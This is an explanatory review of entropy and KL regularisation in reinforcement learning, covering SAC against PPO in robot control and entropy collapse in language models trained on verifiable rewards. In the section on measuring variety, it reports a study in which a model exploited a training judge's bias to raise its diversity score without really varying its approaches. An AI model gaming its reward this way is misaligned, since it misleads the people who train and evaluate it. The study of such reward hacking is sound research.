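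A more flexible policy would only partly solve this. Dong, Cheng and Zhang, in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, replace the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which can represent several peaks. In the toy problem, a perfectly flexible policy would return to the 57.4 per cent tilt and so still favour the bad branch.

### The mistake is in the optimum

The general version of the toy problem is a theorem about any MDP with continuous actions. Zhang and colleagues pick a state and insert a new state before each of its possible successors. In the new state, a range of actions with width w₁ continues to the original successor, while another range with width w₂ ends the episode with a chosen reward. If these two outcomes are worth Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the new state is

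α ln( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

The designer can set each action's value to any number by adjusting the widths and the final reward. The softmax policy in the original state depends only on these values, so the designer can make it follow any probability distribution over actions. An ordinary agent takes an action that continues, and a small extra reward makes up for the delay, so its best policy doesn't change.

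Doing this at every state gives a problem in which the optimal entropy-regularised policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original problem, while the best ordinary policy earns as much as before. The earlier bound on lost reward doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to problems with finitely many actions.

A learning algorithm that converges perfectly would converge to the bad policy, so more exploration or longer training wouldn't help. The theorem shows that such problems exist for any starting MDP, but not how often real tasks look like this.

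### SAC against PPO

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with its entropy weight α set to 0.2, with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five random seeds for each task. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a quadrotor along a straight line and controlling a small four-legged robot. SAC learned to fly well with a simplified quadrotor that had fewer controls, but it always failed when it had to set the speed of all four rotors, although PPO could succeed.

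A second critic was also trained on SAC's own data, with entropy left out. In one situation where the vehicle was drifting off the track, SAC's usual critic favoured an action that took it further away, while the second critic favoured steering back. PPO had learned to steer back and brake. SAC's data therefore contained the information it needed, but the entropy term kept its usual critic from favouring the correction.

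SAC did better on three other tasks. In one, a wall stood between the agent and its goal. The PPO agent moved towards the goal, became less and less random, and got stuck in front of the wall. The SAC agent explored more widely and went round it.

A difference in performance between SAC and PPO could have causes other than randomness, since SAC reuses old data and PPO mostly doesn't. Kleuker and colleagues found that SAC performed better, most clearly on continuous control, when they trained its critic on longer stretches of stored experience without changing the policy objective.

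Changing how SAC uses entropy is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues built a version called SAC-AdaEnt, which compares the two critics in each state and updates the policy using the plain critic where they differ greatly. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

| Version of SAC | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper (one-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
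| Automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is good evidence that entropy in the critic caused much of the failure. The vehicle result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion because the scores vary so much. Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly becomes unrealistic with many action dimensions.

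### Does automatic temperature tuning help?

When SAC tunes its own temperature, it raises α if the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers α if it is above. The temperature then acts as the Lagrange multiplier on an entropy constraint, measuring how much return the policy gives up for a small increase in the required entropy. One reason to tune α, according to *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), is that the scale of the action values often changes a lot as the policy improves, so a fixed temperature can become unsuitable.

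Automatic tuning usually targets an entropy of −1 nat per action dimension. On a range from −1 to 1, a uniform choice over about 18 per cent of the range has this entropy. In the tests above, automatic tuning raised the average score for the vehicle but lowered it for the quadrotor and the hopper. SAC with automatic tuning never overtook PPO on the tasks where SAC had failed. The temperature is the same in every state, so it can't be low when the vehicle has to brake and high when the road is clear.

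Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, address another problem, which is that the critic's target changes whenever α does, even if the agent's behaviour and rewards stay the same. They train separate critics for reward and future entropy, neither of which includes α. They also replace the entropy target for each step with a budget for the whole path, so the agent can be precise at some moments and random at others.

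On a simulated humanoid, these changes raised the score of a strong SAC variant from 10,829 to 12,542. Ordinary SAC scored 9,336 and PPO scored 6,869. Lowering the entropy target added 626 points, separating the critics added 331, and the path budget added 756. The best target was −20 nats per joint, 20 times the default, which corresponds to almost no randomness. Zhan and colleagues chose it because very random actions make the humanoid fall over.

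### Newer versions of SAC

SAC's failure on the four-legged robot doesn't seem to be general. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned SAC on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. The redesigned version performed about as well as PPO on simpler robots, including four-legged ones, and much better on humanoids and robotic hands. It also cut the training time for a real walking humanoid from hours to minutes.

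The redesign uses larger networks, far more simulated data and fewer updates, and limits the size of the network's weights. Its entropy target corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15, or −0.48 nats, in each action dimension, which is slightly more random than the usual default. Kim and colleagues still include entropy in the critic's target, so the bifurcation theorem also applies to their algorithm. Their results show that many demanding robot tasks don't contain a serious trap of this kind, or that a well-tuned temperature is low enough to avoid it.

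They are weaker evidence that entropy itself helps. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses fast versions of both SAC and TD3, and TD3 has no entropy bonus. The paper attributes the speed of such methods to reusing simulated data.

*Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that entropy is not always beneficial. The main risk it lists for ordinary reinforcement learning is that randomness slows the agent's use of what it has learned. The toy problem shows a more serious risk, that the agent never comes to prefer the better branch.

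### When should each effect dominate?

Randomness should help most when several routes earn similar rewards, something may block one of them, and the agent can recover from small mistakes, as in pushing a puck around a barrier. It should do more harm than good when performing well requires precise actions but the agent can take almost any action once it has failed.

The number of action dimensions matters because the entropies of independent choices add up. Suppose that staying on course confines each of a quadrotor's four rotors to a tenth of its range, while drifting away allows any setting. At α = 0.2, drifting earns 0.2 × 4 × ln 10 = 1.84 more per step from the entropy term. The reward in the quadrotor task falls by 5 per unit of distance from the target, so this bonus would offset being 0.37 units further away at every step. So a temperature that is harmless in the toy problem could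 still distort the behaviour of an agent with more controls.

Raising the temperature increases both the protection and the bias. An engineer who mainly wants exploration can avoid much of the bias by using entropy only in the policy update, as Yu and colleagues did on SimpleChain. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* tried entropy in both the actor and the critic on tasks where robots learn from images. The paper recommends using entropy in the actor, with equal exploration noise in every state, because this worked well across tasks and was easier to tune.

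## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning stay random?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, each action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The reward usually comes once, at the end. For a maths problem, a program might give 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

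Training starts from a model that already writes fluently and with some randomness, the reference model π_ref. The usual regulariser is a KL penalty for departing from it:

J(π) = E[ R(y) ] − β D(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a complete response, R(y) is its reward and β is the temperature. Some developers leave out the penalty, and some add an entropy bonus to the training loss, usually the average entropy per token.

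Adding plain entropy to the return would reward gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 random tokens has an entropy of about 11,500 nats. Even at α = 0.001 this adds 11.5 to the return, so gibberish would outscore a correct answer worth 1. The KL penalty prevents this because the reference model gives gibberish almost no probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that minus the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its responses under the reference model. The penalty therefore contains both an entropy bonus and a reward for text the reference model is likely to produce.

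### The best policy for three possible answers

The best policy is the tilted default policy again, applied to whole responses:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 30 per cent of the time, B 3 per cent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise.

| Rewards for A, B and a wrong answer | β | A | B | Wrong |
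|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | – | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 | practically 0 |
| 1, 1.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1, 1.1, 0 | 0.001 | practically 0 | practically 1 | practically 0 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give two reasons why this optimum often favours a single kind of answer. When correct answers earn equal rewards, they keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so an answer that was ten times as likely as another stays ten times as likely, however small β is. When rewards differ even slightly, a small β turns that difference into a large difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a common setting, an extra reward of 0.1 multiplies an answer's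 odds by more than 10⁴³. An ordinary entropy bonus amplifies reward differences in the same way.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes instead that KL regularisation prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. Both descriptions fit the formula, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

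### Entropy collapse

The entropy of the next token often falls sharply early in training, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

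Accuracy R and average token entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. We can read exp(H) as the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among. At zero entropy this number is 1 and accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. If entropy starts at 0.6 nats and falls to 0.1, the model has already made 87 per cent of the gain that the curve allows. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of training, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

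They explain the fall using the advantage A(s, a), which measures how much better a token does than average. Under a natural policy gradient with step size η, one small update changes the entropy in a state by roughly

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( ln π(a|s), A(s, a) )

Entropy falls when the more likely tokens also have the higher advantages. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, raising the more likely one to 0.85 lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.42 nats, while raising the rarer one to 0.25 increases it to 0.56. The models' likely tokens tended to have higher advantages, so the covariance between probability and advantage stayed positive and entropy kept falling. A few tokens contributed far more to this covariance than the rest.

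Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse. Entropy was 0.015 nats per token after training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, compared with 0.88 after training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

Even a collapsed model can produce many different texts. In the same study, a model trained with the standard algorithm GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same question, ended with an entropy of 0.018 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to 18 nats, as much entropy as a choice among about 65 million equally likely texts. Most of these texts might differ only in wording.

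### Does training reach the optimum?

Cui and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, so every policy that always answered correctly scored equally well under the objective, including one that varied its answers. The objective therefore allowed the collapse in entropy but did not require it.

Training can reduce variety even when the optimum does not require it. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, A and B both earn 1, there is no KL penalty, and each answer has its own parameter. A plain policy gradient raises an answer's parameter in proportion to its probability times its advantage. A and B have the same advantage, but A is ten times as likely, so its parameter at first rises ten times as fast. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1 per cent, A is about 128 times as likely as B, and the probability of B has dropped from 3 to 0.8 per cent even though B is correct. A natural policy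 gradient would have kept A ten times as likely as B.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a similar case by training a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary KL-regularised runs ended up outputting only one number, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured. But with equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, which was the same for every run, so runs that settled on different numbers can't all have reached it.

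Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues blame the training process, in which a model can concentrate on some likely parts of its target and underweight others. They instead start from an explicit target that removes wrong answers but keeps the relative probabilities of correct ones. With equal rewards and a small β, this target is practically the same as the KL-regularised optimum, which in the example is 91 per cent A and 9 per cent B. GX-Chen and colleagues want a different target, in which A and B are equally likely.

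### Which kind of variety disappears?

A fall in entropy can be harmless if the model is only making fewer mistakes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) divides the entropy of a response into uncertainty about whether it will be correct, variety among wrong responses and variety among correct ones. It then divides the variety among correct responses into differences in strategy and differences in how the same strategy is worded.

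One study compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with one run for each combination. In all 12 final models, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones. But in every measurable case, training also narrowed the range of correct strategies to some extent.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports that GRPO reduced the variety of correct answers, measured in three different ways, on all six sets of maths problems. On one set, a score for the variety of equations fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

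Token entropy alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. One of Yu, Li and Wu's methods drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model solved 71 per cent of the problems in a standard maths test. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy kept improving when an adaptive bonus held entropy near its starting level. This is evidence against treating Cui and colleagues' curve as a general law that models must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Cui and colleagues also say the curve may not be universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns.

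### Entropy bonuses and clipping

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a weight of 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

Other remedies change which tokens the algorithm learns from. GRPO normally makes several updates from the same batch of responses. Clipping stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by 20 per cent. A good token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. "Clip-higher" raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, which lets the probability of rare tokens increase more.

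Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act on tokens with unusually high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. Jin and colleagues instead reduce the weight of tokens with positive advantages when entropy is low. They compared these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on maths.

| Method | Final entropy per token | Average accuracy, maths | Maths problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Average accuracy, coding and instruction following |
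|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |

All five remedies increased the share of maths problems that the model could solve at least once, but average accuracy hardly changed. They also worsened performance outside maths, almost entirely in coding, where average accuracy was 12.4 per cent with GRPO and between 5.9 and 7.9 per cent with the remedies. The share of coding problems solved at least once changed much less. These more random models could apparently still write the correct programs but made more mistakes, as we might expect if one bad token can break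 a program.

Using each batch for only one update, with no added term, did about as well as several of the remedies. The model trained this way solved 74.4 per cent of the maths problems at least once, and its average accuracy was 44.1 per cent.

Cui and colleagues report larger benefits. KL-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. But when Yu, Li and Wu trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on one maths test dropped from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps, as responses ran up to the length limit without giving an answer in the required format.

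Petrenko and colleagues trained models on maths and on AppWorld, a test of completing tasks with tools. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90 per cent of their entropy. The team's own method, REPO, gives rare tokens extra credit and adjusts that credit to keep entropy near its starting value. Models trained with REPO scored higher than those trained with GRPO. Entropy also helped with later learning, because when the team trained models on one task and then the other, the GRPO models did much worse on the second task than models that had kept their entropy.

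Some reported entropy collapses may come from rounding. Petrenko and colleagues found that storing log-probabilities in a common 16-bit format made clipping stricter for tokens whose probability was rising and looser for those whose probability was falling. When they fixed this and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly in a clip-higher run that had previously collapsed. Their best AppWorld result came from an algorithm that uses each batch only once, with the more precise format and no entropy term.

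Chen, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, report that changing the clipping limits during training improved performance on several benchmarks. *STARE* (2026) reports that a higher sampling temperature only delays the collapse in entropy.

### Rewarding variety directly

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimal policy gives varied answers. Their method, MARA, finds the good answer that the reference model is most likely to give, then raises the rewards of rarer good answers to make up for their lower probability. In the example at β = 0.1, B would earn 1 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.23, which makes it as likely as A.

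In the test with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended questions, the two versions of MARA averaged 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 for ordinary training. The reward used in training fell by about 1 per cent, but the score from a separate reward model rose. One of the diversity measures did not improve.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In *SetPO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward each response for how much it adds to the variety of the set of responses. They report higher accuracy on single and multiple attempts.

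These methods depend on measuring the right kind of variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a language model for variety, with a second model judging whether its correct solutions used different approaches. This training judge gave the resulting solutions a higher diversity score than a separate judge did (1.66 against 1.43), whereas for models trained without the reward, the separate judge gave the higher scores. The model had learned to exploit the training judge's bias, and according to the separate judge, the reward had not increased the variety of approaches.

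### Do these terms make a model keep its options open?

None of these studies tests whether an entropy or KL term makes a language model favour actions that preserve its future options. The formulas suggest that the usual versions of these terms do little to encourage this.

A penalty relative to the reference model, like one relative to a uniform default policy, cancels the advantage of having many options. If every response is correct and the reference model uses two openings equally often, the optimal policy also uses them equally often, even if one opening has 1,000 possible continuations and the other has only one.

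The KL-regularised optimum favours openings from which the reference model is more likely to succeed. If two openings were equally likely before training, and the reference model succeeds 90 per cent of the time after the first and 30 per cent after the second, a small β makes the first three times as likely as the second. This is a preference for reward, and extra continuations that fail add almost nothing to an opening's probability.

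The entropy bonuses in these experiments are absolute, but they appear only in the training loss, so they don't reward the model for choices it could make later. REPO's extra credit doesn't reward the model for those choices either.

Cui and colleagues found that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov led to longer responses. Neither method rewards later entropy, so the increase more likely came from longer reasoning helping the model find correct answers than from an incentive to keep making choices. Including absolute entropy in the return could create such an incentive, as in the stopping example. At α = 0.001 and 0.3 nats per token, another 1,000 tokens would add 0.3 to the return.

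A KL penalty could also preserve an existing preference. If the reference model already tends to keep its options open, perhaps because it learned from text by people who do, the penalty grows if the policy loses that tendency during training.
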